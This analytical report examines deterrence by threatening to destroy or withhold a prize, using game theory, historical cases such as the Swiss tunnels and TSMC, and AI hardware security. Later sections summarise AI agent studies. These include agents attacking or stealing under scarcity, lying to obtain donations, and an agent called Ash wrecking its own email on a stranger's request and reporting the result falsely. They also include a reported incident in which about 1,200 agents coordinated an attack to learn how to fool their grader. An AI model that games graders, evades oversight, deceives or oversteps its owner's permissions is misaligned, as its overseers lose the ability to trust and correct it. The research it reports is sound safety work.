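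A fallback agreement can offer less. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original demands conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this method can leave each agent no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the hall, giving in is worth nothing to the Attacker and 10 units to the Defender. If both turned out to be bound, the Attacker could therefore stay at home while the Defender destroyed all but 10 units. Both would prefer this to payoffs of −0.5 and 0.5.

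Even this fallback changes the incentives, because it removes the risk of binding oneself (own application). Without it, the Attacker risks half a unit by binding itself and the Defender risks 9.5. Under the fallback, a collision is exactly as good for each agent as giving way. If both respond by always binding themselves, they destroy 90 units every time. The agreement helps only if the agents bind themselves no more often than they would have without it.

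The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem and considers two possible requirements. The first is that an agent must make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the agreement. The second, which is stricter, is that it must make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no agreement, meets the first requirement and fails the second.

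The agents must also choose among many possible improvements. Calling off the attack in the hall leaves 100 units to divide, and any division that gives the Defender at least half a unit beats the collision for both. The Defender and the Attacker will prefer opposite ends of this range, so they can end up fighting over the fallback as they did over the original resources. DiGiovanni and colleagues find conditions under which agents would each choose to take part, but these include assumptions about what the agents believe about opponents who refuse. Even if an arrangement improves on what the agents would have done by default, one of them may prefer a third available option.

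Surrogate goals also have to be believable. Baumann (2018), in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. An agent that avoids death every day shows that it cares about survival, but a good surrogate goal should almost never affect behaviour, so observers have little reason to think it is real. To prove the goal is real, the agent could waste resources on it or let others inspect its design. The threatener may also know something that makes the original target more attractive. The agent can compensate by making the surrogate easier to threaten, but this weakens its bargaining position.

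Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. One type of threat is that a rival will spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the market. In the surrogate version, the rival will burn the $100 instead. The experiment measured whether models gave in equally often to both versions across 101 scenarios.

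Telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training them on suitable examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context. This procedure had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to a threat, the procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The scenarios allowed only two answers, giving in or refusing, and the experiment did not test whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat.

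Timing may matter as much as design. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has no wish to inflate its demands, because it cares about the threats they may provoke, whereas an agent that sets its demands first has no stake in those threats and may ask for too much. A hasty commitment to attack or to burn the hall could therefore rule out the safer arrangement later. A safety rule that forbids an AI to change its goals without human approval could do the same, because the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.

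## What human conflicts show about ruining or withholding the prize

Weak states have often held railways, mines or factories that a stronger neighbour wanted, and a few have threatened to wreck them. Other weak parties have stored so little that they were hardly worth robbing. These cases help test the models, which assume that the Attacker hears the threat, believes it and cares about the prize.

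### The Swiss tunnels

After the fall of France in June 1940, Germany and Italy had Switzerland almost surrounded. Italy depended on imported coal, much of which arrived through the Gotthard railway tunnel in the Swiss Alps. Tages-Anzeiger's *In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen* (2016) reports that on 14 June the businessman and politician Gottlieb Duttweiler proposed mining the tunnel along its entire 15 kilometres in a letter to General Henri Guisan, head of the Swiss army. Duttweiler estimated that 26 coal trains used the Gotthard every day, carrying almost 20,000 tonnes, and that the Brenner line through Austria carried only about a quarter as much. He meant the explosives only as a threat, and noted that the work could not be kept entirely secret.

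Guisan disagreed. He thought that Germany and Italy valued Switzerland for its working railways, and that mining them might provoke the threat of invasion it was meant to prevent. The project would also have taken about two years and 59 million francs, and Britain refused to supply the explosives. The Swiss dropped the project.

Later in 1940, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary at the German foreign ministry, wrote to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. The Swiss completed their demolition scheme only in 1942, according to *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (Farquet, 2022), so at least one senior German official believed the threat well before Switzerland could fully carry it out. Tages-Anzeiger concludes that the idea reached Hitler, but a letter to Ribbentrop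 is weak evidence of what Hitler thought.

Germany never invaded, and Farquet ranks the possible reasons. German strategy comes first. The mountains made Switzerland a poor route into France, and once France had fallen, Hitler turned to Britain and then to the Soviet Union. Second is the reluctance of Italy, where Mussolini had reasons to keep a buffer against Germany. Farquet puts the railway third, but calls it the real asset Switzerland held. The army mattered less. Most German invasion plans drafted that summer and autumn assumed 9 to 11.5 divisions would be enough, and in July Switzerland cut its forces from 450,000 to about 150,000.

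Unlike the Defender's hall, the tunnels were already being used by Germany and Italy in peacetime, so an invasion would have put at risk something they had, as well as spoiling something they might gain. The condition for deterrence counts this existing use as trade that the Attacker would lose by attacking. If the Attacker already gets 60 units of value from renting the hall's processors, the share that the Defender must threaten to destroy falls from 94% to about 28% (own example). Guisan's objection and Duttweiler's plan both relied on this trade. Guisan wanted to protect it by keeping Switzerland useful to Germany and Italy, while Duttweiler wanted to make its loss certain if they invaded.

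A threat of this kind weakens if the Attacker can get the same thing elsewhere. Nickels (2025), in *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence*, doubts that the threat to destroy the tunnels swayed Hitler in 1943, because the German army had other routes by then. Guisan privately told a German intelligence officer that March that the Swiss would destroy the Alpine railways if Germany invaded, but it is unclear whether the message reached anyone senior. Nickels does think Swiss defences helped deter the German generals, though not Hitler, for a short time in 1940.

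Historians disagree about how much of a German threat there was to deter. Farquet thinks the danger of invasion was never high. Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion* reports on a book by the German historian Stefan Schäfer, who found plans for a surprise attack at the start of 1941 and considers them a serious threat. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* notes that experts hold many different opinions on whether Germany intended to attack and why it did not.

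### How little a non-invasion proves

Nickels compares Switzerland with three other countries that had something Germany wanted.

| Country | What it could have ruined | Threat to Germany | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Power stations that served its iron mines; ball-bearing factories | A diplomat raised the power stations several times in talks; no public threat | Germany did not invade; Sweden sold it ore and let its troops cross |
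| Romania | Oil fields | King Carol threatened destruction through an intermediary, but sent conflicting messages | A general overthrew the king in September 1940 and joined Germany's alliance in November |
| Czechoslovakia | The Škoda arms works | None | Germany took over the works and nearly 300 good tanks |

Clearer threats may not explain why the countries that made them appear to have done better. Sweden also lay away from the main fighting and gave Germany much of what it asked for, so appeasement explains its survival at least as well. In April 1943, Sweden's ball-bearing company completed a plan to destroy its own equipment, but it kept the plan secret, so the plan could not deter anyone. In Romania, the man who made the threat lost power before anyone could test it.

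Nickels doubts that a threat to blow up Škoda would have saved Czechoslovakia. Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's rearmament economy, wanted the factory, but Hitler wanted to destroy the Czechoslovak state and might even have preferred to do it by force. In the earlier notation, e (the value of eliminating the Defender) was much larger than the factory's value.

Even when a threat helps prevent an invasion, the outcome is only weak evidence that it did. Suppose the Swiss threat was equally likely to have mattered or not, and the chance of an invasion was 10% if it mattered and 20% if it did not. Learning that no invasion took place then raises the probability that the threat mattered only from 50% to about 53% (own example). Documents such as Weizsäcker's letter are better evidence because they show what the other side believed, though not what it would have done otherwise. Farquet warns against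 confident counterfactuals. In his example, the Germans might have wanted to draw French troops into a small neutral country, as they did in Belgium. Apparent weakness would then have protected Switzerland, because a country that France seemed unlikely to help would have been a less attractive target.

Adding more cases doesn't fix this. All four countries faced the same unusual opponent, so their cases are closer to one test than to four. The selection of cases is also a problem, because failed threats leave wreckage and are easier to find. Historians may never record a threat that works so well that nobody considers attacking, and a state that expects a threat to fail may never make it.

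### Burning what is already lost

One such failure is the burning of Kuwait's oil wells. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and held its oil fields until a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. As they retreated, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, so the thieves burned the prize rather than the owners.

Iraq had threatened to destroy oil fields if it was attacked, and the Americans took the threat seriously. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that the United States would not tolerate the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. Neither threat deterred the other side. The coalition expected fires but attacked anyway, and Iraq then set them even though it expected to be punished.

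The coalition's aims explain much of this. It wanted to end the occupation and weaken Iraq, and burning wells did not prevent either. The damage was also smaller than the pictures suggested. Crews put out the last fire in November 1991. The fires had consumed perhaps one or two per cent of Kuwait's reserves, and most of the oil was still underground, where it could not be burned.

The case does fit the earlier point that an agent certain to lose a resource will destroy it if it has even a slight wish to harm the winner. Hitler gave a similar order on 19 March 1945, telling his armies to leave the advancing Allies as little usable infrastructure as possible. The targets included the southern entrance of the Simplon tunnel, which the Germans, rather than the Swiss, now planned to blow up. But the Swiss National Museum's *Showdown at the Simplon* (2020) describes how Italian partisans and the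 Swiss secret service foiled the plot on 22 April. German preparations had begun the previous November, which gave others time to discover them. Anyone who expects to own or use the prize afterwards has a motive to prevent its destruction.

Neither army was destroying its own property, however. Iraq had held the wells for about seven months, and Germany was about to leave Italy. An owner who has built something and might still keep it has much more to lose, so these cases are weak evidence of whether such an owner would destroy it.

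### Taiwan's chip factories

The modern proposal closest to the Defender's traps comes from *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), which suggests that Taiwan and the United States should plan to destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if China invades. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips. The paper's title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

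McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they want to make conquest unattractive rather than impossible. In 2020, factories in China made only 6% of the chips the country used. If TSMC's factories stopped working, Chinese industry would run short of chips during a war, and the shortage would last for years. As with the Swiss tunnels, the threat is mostly that the attacker would lose something it already gets through trade.

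McKinney and Harris recognise that China has to believe the threat, and suggest an automatic mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger. The United States could also prepare to evacuate the engineers who run the factories. Any such plan would have to work quickly. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours, and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

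The factories are only part of what China wants from Taiwan. If they made up a fifth of the island's value to China, destroying all of them would leave four fifths of the prize. McKinney and Harris accept that the threat would not be enough by itself, so they would add sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and a warning that American allies might acquire nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to make peace more acceptable to China by restating that it does not support Taiwanese independence. Making peace better for China helps meet the condition for deterrence in the same way as making an attack worse for China.

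Critics objected mainly to the harm the plan would do to Taiwan. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, so destroying the factories would weaken its defence during the war. McKinney and Harris had argued that Taiwan would look unwilling to take risks if it refused even to consider such self-harm. The critics reply that a signal doesn't become effective just because it harms the sender. A Council on Foreign Relations article also calls the threat unnecessary and counterproductive.

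The National Interest argues instead for an embargo on chips for China, which is much like scrambling. Advanced factories depend on skilled engineers and on foreign supplies, many of which come from a handful of American companies. If China could get neither, it could capture the buildings intact and still be unable to run them properly, while a Taiwan that survived could start production again. The weakness is that many people and companies would hold the "key", and China might pressure or hire any of them.

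Both versions may weaken over time. China and the United States are spending billions to depend less on Taiwan's chips. The more chips China can make at home, the less it would lose by invading Taiwan, whether someone destroyed the factories there or cut off their supplies.

The proposal has already been used in a disinformation campaign, which its inventors presumably did not want. SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) describes how the campaign mixed genuine material with half-truths and lies to alarm people in Taiwan, and judges that it partly succeeded. When someone proposes destroying the prize as a deterrent, an Attacker can use the proposal to turn the Defender against its allies, especially if the allies suggested it.

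McKinney was still discussing the idea in December 2024, when he summarised it in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* as a threat by Taiwan to destroy its own chip-making machinery. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby had called destroying the factories imperative if China tried to capture them. The Senate confirmed Colby as the Pentagon's head of policy in April 2025. His view falls well short of the public commitment that McKinney and Harris wanted, so it doesn't test whether such a commitment would deter China.

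Colby also thinks the decision should not be left to Taiwan. This may make the threat easier to believe, because the United States would be destroying someone else's property and has its own reasons to keep the factories from China. But Taiwan would then have to worry that the United States, which would lose less, might destroy the factories when Taiwan would still prefer to wait.

### Villages with little to steal

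A weak party can avoid producing the prize until somebody has paid, instead of destroying it when a thief arrives. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) finds this method in the reports of about 20 European travellers to west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically with 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They had more guns than most villages and could leave before anyone caught them. Villagers could not move away, and refusing to trade did not stop a caravan from taking what it wanted.

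According to Leeson, the villagers kept small stocks and sold on credit. The caravan paid first, in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and came back later for the goods. Until then the rubber was still in the trees and the ivory on the elephants, so there was little to take. The traveller Paul Pogge wrote that traders had to wait "months and years" for their goods. Another traveller wrote that no one could trade there successfully without giving credit.

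Credit also gave the caravan a reason to protect the village. Dead or ruined villagers could not deliver the goods they owed, and a rival that robbed them would take goods the caravan had already paid for. The payment added little for raiders to steal, because the villagers soon drank or smoked much of it.

This does not work for some kinds of wealth, since villages could not make livestock or slaves disappear until a buyer had paid. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a main export, and many in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and exports had shifted to ivory, rubber and wax. This change is the best evidence in the study because it matches the theory's prediction about which goods credit can protect.

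A village with a lot of livestock had to rely more on the caravan's patience. Suppose trade is worth 60 units to a caravan and staying at home is worth 30 (own example). If the village has little to steal, the caravan will trade on credit as long as it values later goods at more than half as much as immediate ones. If it can seize animals worth 45, the threshold rises to three quarters, and less patient caravans will plunder. Leeson argues that such villages demanded tribute from peaceful traders to make up for losses to violent ones. In this example, a caravan that values later goods at 90% of immediate ones would pay up to 9 units for the right to trade.

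Other explanations are possible. Merchants also pay in advance where nobody fears robbery, for example when a supplier cannot afford to hunt or harvest without the money. Stocks may have been small because caravans came irregularly. Many of the travellers were traders and saw the villages from the buyer's side. The study shows that credit and superior force coexisted for decades and that the theory fits the pattern, but it cannot measure how many raids credit prevented.

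### A laboratory economy with free theft

Experiments can at least control what people are able to steal. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* (*Experimental Economics*) examines an economy where participants can specialise in production and trade. The study adjusted simulated agents until they behaved like human participants whose property was externally protected, then used those agents to predict what people would do once anyone could take anyone else's goods at no cost.

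The prediction was wrong. In five of the six sessions, the human participants developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which each took goods from the other, which worked like a trade. This exchange then displaced theft. When the simulated agents were given the same option, they adopted it, and their results again matched the human ones.

This is striking because, under the condition for deterrence, only destroying the whole prize deters an Attacker that has nothing to lose. The participants did better without any explosives, because each gained from the other's continued production. But each participant could take from the other, while the Defender in the hall can take nothing from the Attacker. There were also only six sessions. If each session is an independent trial, five successes in six are consistent with a success rate anywhere between 36% and almost 100% (own calculation).

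### Credit from a superintelligence

Thompson adapts Leeson's model to an AI that has a single chance to steal. Humans deter the theft by producing only enough to live on. The humans first choose how much to produce, and the AI then steals, trades or ignores them. If the humans have only enough to live on, the AI pays in the first stage of a trade and the humans deliver in the second.

Thompson only ranks the payoffs. The numbers in this table are this report's own example and follow that ranking, with the AI's payoff first and the humans' second. The AI values second-stage goods at 80% of immediate ones.

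| Humans produce | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | 100, −40 | 60, 50 | 30, 30 |
| Enough to live on | 10, −5 | 48, 50 (paying in advance) | 30, 10 |

If the humans produce a surplus, the AI steals it, because 100 is more than 60 or 30. If they produce only enough to live on, the AI gets 10 by stealing, 30 by ignoring them and 48 by paying in advance, so it pays. The humans can foresee this and choose not to produce a surplus. In general, let E be the value of trade to the AI, I the value of ignoring the humans, and β the fraction at which it values second-stage goods. The AI pays in advance when

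β ≥ I/E.

Here the limit is 30/60, or 0.5. A less patient AI would leave the humans alone with their 10 units, which leaves them poor but better off than if they were robbed.

The humans must also want to deliver once they have been paid. In the model, if they produce nothing, the AI comes back and takes what little they have. They then get 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 46 units instead of 50, so they keep their promise. But the model leaves out the effort of doing the work. If avoiding that effort were worth more than 4 units to them, they would do better to take the payment and stay idle (own calculation). The small stock that protects them from theft also limits what they can lose by cheating. In Leeson's sources, one trader dealt with this problem by seizing ten men and ten goats when a chief could not repay.

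A superintelligence could probably find harsher penalties, but it might then use them to make people work without pay. Thompson considers enslavement separately and argues that a patient AI would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time. This incentive to keep captives productive would protect them much less than being able to refuse.

### Can an agent withhold its future work?

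Selling on credit does not protect the Defender's processors, just as it does not protect livestock, because whoever seizes a processor also gets its future processing time. The Attacker can run its own programs on the processor and may not need the Defender at all.

The Defender could copy the villagers more closely by owning very little. With the original odds and cost of an attack, robbery makes no sense if the hall holds less than about 5.6 units of anything worth stealing (own calculation). The Defender could rent processors when it has paid work and return them afterwards, so it would need no traps and have no false alarms. But somebody has to own the processors, so renting moves the theft problem to the owner and lets the owner switch the Defender off.

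The Defender can withhold its skill if the Attacker lacks it. For instance, it might offer to design a better battery and ask for payment before it starts. It should take payment in electricity or processing time that it can use immediately, as the villagers did with tobacco, because payment in processors would add to what the Attacker could steal.

This works only if the Attacker cannot steal the skill itself. A caravan that captured a rubber collector got one worker, who might refuse or run away. An Attacker that captures the Defender's program can make thousands of copies, test them on problems with known answers and keep those that cooperate. So the Defender has to keep its model weights encrypted or out of the Attacker's reach, and sell the results of its work without handing over the program that produces them.

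## What today's computers and AI agents allow

Selling results while keeping the program secret works only if the Defender can keep its model weights away from a thief. Existing computers can protect stored data fairly well, but they protect processors, energy and processing time much less well.

### Erasing the key

Many modern disks encrypt everything they store with a random key held inside the disk. To wipe such a disk, the owner orders it to replace the key, and the old contents become unreadable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "cryptographic erase" in Special Publication 800-88, its guidelines for clearing storage media. For a Defender under attack, the main advantage is speed. Overwriting a 20-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes per second takes about 22 hours (own calculation), while replacing a 256-bit key takes a moment.

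The method works only if the disk encrypted the data from the start and the owner erases every copy of the key, including backups.

Certified security modules can erase keys automatically. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules, has four levels. At level 3, a module with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens it. At level 4, the module must detect attempts to get through its casing from any direction and protect itself against extreme temperatures and voltages. The IBM payment card described earlier is one such device. A module holds only keys, but if its master key encrypts the keys to every disk in the hall, erasing that master key makes all the disks unreadable.

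The sensors in these modules detect physical tampering, but not an intruder that takes over the Defender's ordinary computers through a network and sends the module decryption requests in the Defender's name.

Erasing the key is also useless once the thief has copied the decrypted weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 44 hours if the Defender limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second (own calculation). A slower connection gives the Defender more time to notice the theft, which raises q, the chance of detecting an attack in time.

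### Protecting weights while they are in use

A processor has to decrypt weights before it can run the model, and an intruder may be able to read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It runs the program in a protected environment that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, introduced the feature with its H100 chip. It typically works in three steps:

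1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected environment and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
2. A server elsewhere checks the signature and sends the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches approved software.
3. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and runs the model there.

If a thief replaces the software, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key. Attestation could also help a Defender make a believable threat, because the Attacker could check which program is running at that moment. This partly solves the earlier problem of an agent replacing its program after others have inspected it, though the Attacker would still have to check the explosives and look for spare keys.

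The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment worth less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected environments on recent Intel and AMD processors. They could also use the stolen keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. The manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore suits a Defender that fears intrusion through a network better than one that fears physical seizure of its hardware.

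Neither method protects the hall's processors or batteries, which make up 75 of its 100 units in the earlier example.

### Energy and processing time

In an ordinary data center, the stored energy is worth very little. Batteries that can run a 10-megawatt hall for five minutes hold about 830 kilowatt-hours, worth roughly $80 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same hall could power about 7,000 advanced processors, worth around $200 million at $30,000 each (own calculation). The batteries are also worth far more than their charge, and a thief could recharge them if they were drained. A threat to waste stored energy makes more sense for an agent that runs off the grid and has stored energy it cannot easily replace.

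Processing time cannot be stored, so if a processor sits idle for an hour, neither agent can use that hour later. If the thief captures a processor, the Defender can keep its future hours from the thief only by damaging or locking it.

A lock may be enough to deter theft even if the thief eventually breaks it, because processors lose value as better ones appear. Suppose the value of an hour on a given processor halves every two years, and the hall contains only processors (own example). To deter the 20-unit attack, the lock must hold until the processors have lost 78% of their value to the thief, which takes about 4.3 years. To deter the 5-unit attack, it must hold for about 8.3 years.

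### Locking stolen processors

Most proposals for locking AI processors or tracking their location aim to stop smuggling, particularly to China. In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to include a way to verify their location. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

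One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A dishonest operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

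A stolen chip can keep working even if its location is known. Under other proposals, a chip would shut down or slow down if an authorised party did not renew its licence before it expired. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, would add a separate processor that checks whether the chip is being used within agreed rules, and would put the chip and processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

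Nvidia opposes building kill switches into its chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor their processors, including their location, but cannot switch them off.

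Phones provide some evidence that a lock can deter thieves. Apple introduced its activation lock in September 2013. City officials reported that over the next twelve months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. Other changes may explain part of the decline, and thieves can still sell a locked phone for parts.

If a lock made the processors worthless to a thief, and encryption did the same for the data, the hall would lose 85 of its 100 units. That is more than the 78% needed to deter the 20-unit attack, but less than the 94% needed to deter the 5-unit attack, because the batteries and the building would still be worth taking.

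The manufacturer or a government would probably control the switch. This could make the threat more believable, because an outsider that locks a stolen chip loses nothing of its own and can unlock the chip after a false alarm. But the Defender would depend on that outsider, and an Attacker that gained control of the switch could shut down the hall without entering it. If the Defender is an AI on someone else's machines, the owner should control the switch, for the reasons given earlier about telling owners from thieves.

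### What AI agents do when they can steal

Language models already have some of the skills a thief would need. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models took over machines on a test network and ran copies of themselves there. Results are mixed in simulations of whether agents steal when they get the chance.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. An agent could share its energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. In the harshest test, two adjacent agents had 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

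The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per model, which is a very small sample. Even a model that never attacked in six trials could have a true attack rate of up to about 46% (own calculation). GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a run in which four agents shared a battery. Once it was empty, all four switched to a forbidden power source and kept drawing on it for the rest of the simulation. Both experiments suggest that scarcity can lead agents to break rules or attack, but in both, the agents had few other ways to survive.

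A longer simulation, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more choices. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents who needed "compute credits" to recharge their energy. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by winning grants that the other agents voted on. Agents could also steal credits, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade all three. The towns differed only in the models that ran the agents. Emergence AI, the company behind the simulation, gives the crime totals in *Emergence World*.

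| Models in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352. Only 24 were thefts, 55 were arson, and the other 158 appear to have been punches. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. One Claude agent stole twice, although no agent in the all-Claude town stole anything. Agents sometimes stole, but theft was not the main form of conflict, even though they needed credits to survive.

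In the all-Claude town, Akkil and colleagues also confirmed 18 cases in which an agent falsely told others it had run out of credits and asked for donations. The same lie could protect a Defender if a thief believed it. But a thief that knows such lies are common has less reason to believe a Defender that claims to have destroyed its store.

These results come from one representative run per town, using inexpensive models that vendors have since replaced. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed the same general pattern, but do not treat the results as a ranking of models.

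### How agents respond to threats

A threat works only on an Attacker that takes expected losses into account, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that language models always do. In its game, four players decide over ten rounds how many tokens to put into a common pot. In one version, they can also pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised humans' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Withholding tokens is milder than theft, but the result suggests that a threat that restrains people may have no effect on a model.

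*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) finds a "credibility trap" in simulated nuclear crises, in which models that believed each other's threats escalated quickly. Two copies of Claude, the pair with the most credible threats, used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also made credible threats, but they did not use nuclear weapons until turn 6 and played for 40 turns. However, two copies of Gemini, whose threats had little credibility, used nuclear weapons on turn 1. Credible threats did not prevent escalation in these games, but the comparison does not show that they caused it.

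A threat to burn the hall is more believable if the Defender is willing to lose something to make the thief worse off. In a game described in *neuralFOMO* (2025), a Qwen model behaved this way, giving up four points of its own to lower its opponent's score. A single choice in a points game is weak evidence of whether a model would burn a hall.

Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment on surrogate goals comes closest to testing a self-destruction threat. Its instructions to the models include the example "Give me the keys, or I'll burn all my money!" But the instructions require the models to treat such a threat like an ordinary one, so their answers do not show how they would react without that instruction. The example also differs from deterring theft because the other side is not trying to take the money.

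### An agent that disabled its own email

One agent damaged its own resources to keep a secret from someone else, though not to deter theft. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, storage and virtual machines, and invited 20 researchers to probe them for two weeks. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the message.

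Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash did the reset, lost access to its mail, and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to set up the email again.

A Defender that relied on such an agent would have several problems. The agent followed a stranger's instructions to wreck something its owner needed. It destroyed its own access to the secret but left the secret intact. Its report was also wrong, so neither an Attacker nor an ally could have relied on that report. Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures and did not measure how often they occur.

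### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether an agent can deter theft by threatening to destroy what the thief wants. The agents in the grid simulation could not throw away their energy when attacked, and the published tool list for the simulated towns includes no way to destroy one's own credits.

A small change to the grid simulation would make such a test possible (own proposal). An agent could announce that it will dump a chosen share of its energy if another agent attacks. In one version, the agent would decide after the attack whether to dump the energy, and in another, the simulation would dump it automatically. Attacks would also have to use energy, because otherwise only a threat to dump everything could deter them. If an attack used 5 units and always succeeded, an agent with 20 units should be able to deter it by threatening to dump 75%. Comparing the two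 versions would show whether commitment matters to language models as much as the theory predicts. Adding false alarms would show how much energy the agents dump needlessly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence from outside a simulation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, covers what the agents did and why. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and more than half of them joined the attack.

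The agents wanted information rather than computing power. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had found a way to produce the right answers anyway. But they believed the automated grader would check how they had done it. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could fool it.

In fact, the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. They attacked because they did not know the prize was worthless for their purpose. Ruining a prize deters a thief only if the thief knows it is ruined before attacking.

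Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the agents' decision to attack. A mean field game describes a large number of similar agents, each of which responds to what the population does as a whole. Let π be an agent's belief that the grader checks how it got its answer, A the rate at which attacking would let it or the group alter the evidence, and η the rate at which it expects attackers to be caught. If the grader checks, attacking may save the agent's score; if it doesn't, attacking only adds a risk. In simplified form, attacking can pay only if

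πA > (1 − π)η,

which means that π must be greater than η/(η + A).

With A = 1 and η = 0.5, an agent attacks if it thinks a check is more than about 33% likely. If η is 2, the threshold rises to about 67% (own example). If the agents cannot alter the evidence at all, A is zero and no agent attacks, as long as it sees some risk of being caught and is not completely certain of a check.

The model also implies that a more believable check gives agents more reason to tamper with it, if they can reach it. The Defender's traps could have the same effect, because an Attacker convinced that the traps work has more reason to look for the detonator first.

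Among the versions of the model that don't assume agents could foresee discoveries, the one that best fits the record does not need agents to influence each other's decisions directly. Its agents differ in their beliefs and respond to six discoveries that other agents posted publicly. Graber notes that a handful of agents made these discoveries and hundreds of others then used them. If one thief found a weakness in a common type of trap, knowledge of it could spread in the same way and put every hall with that trap at risk.

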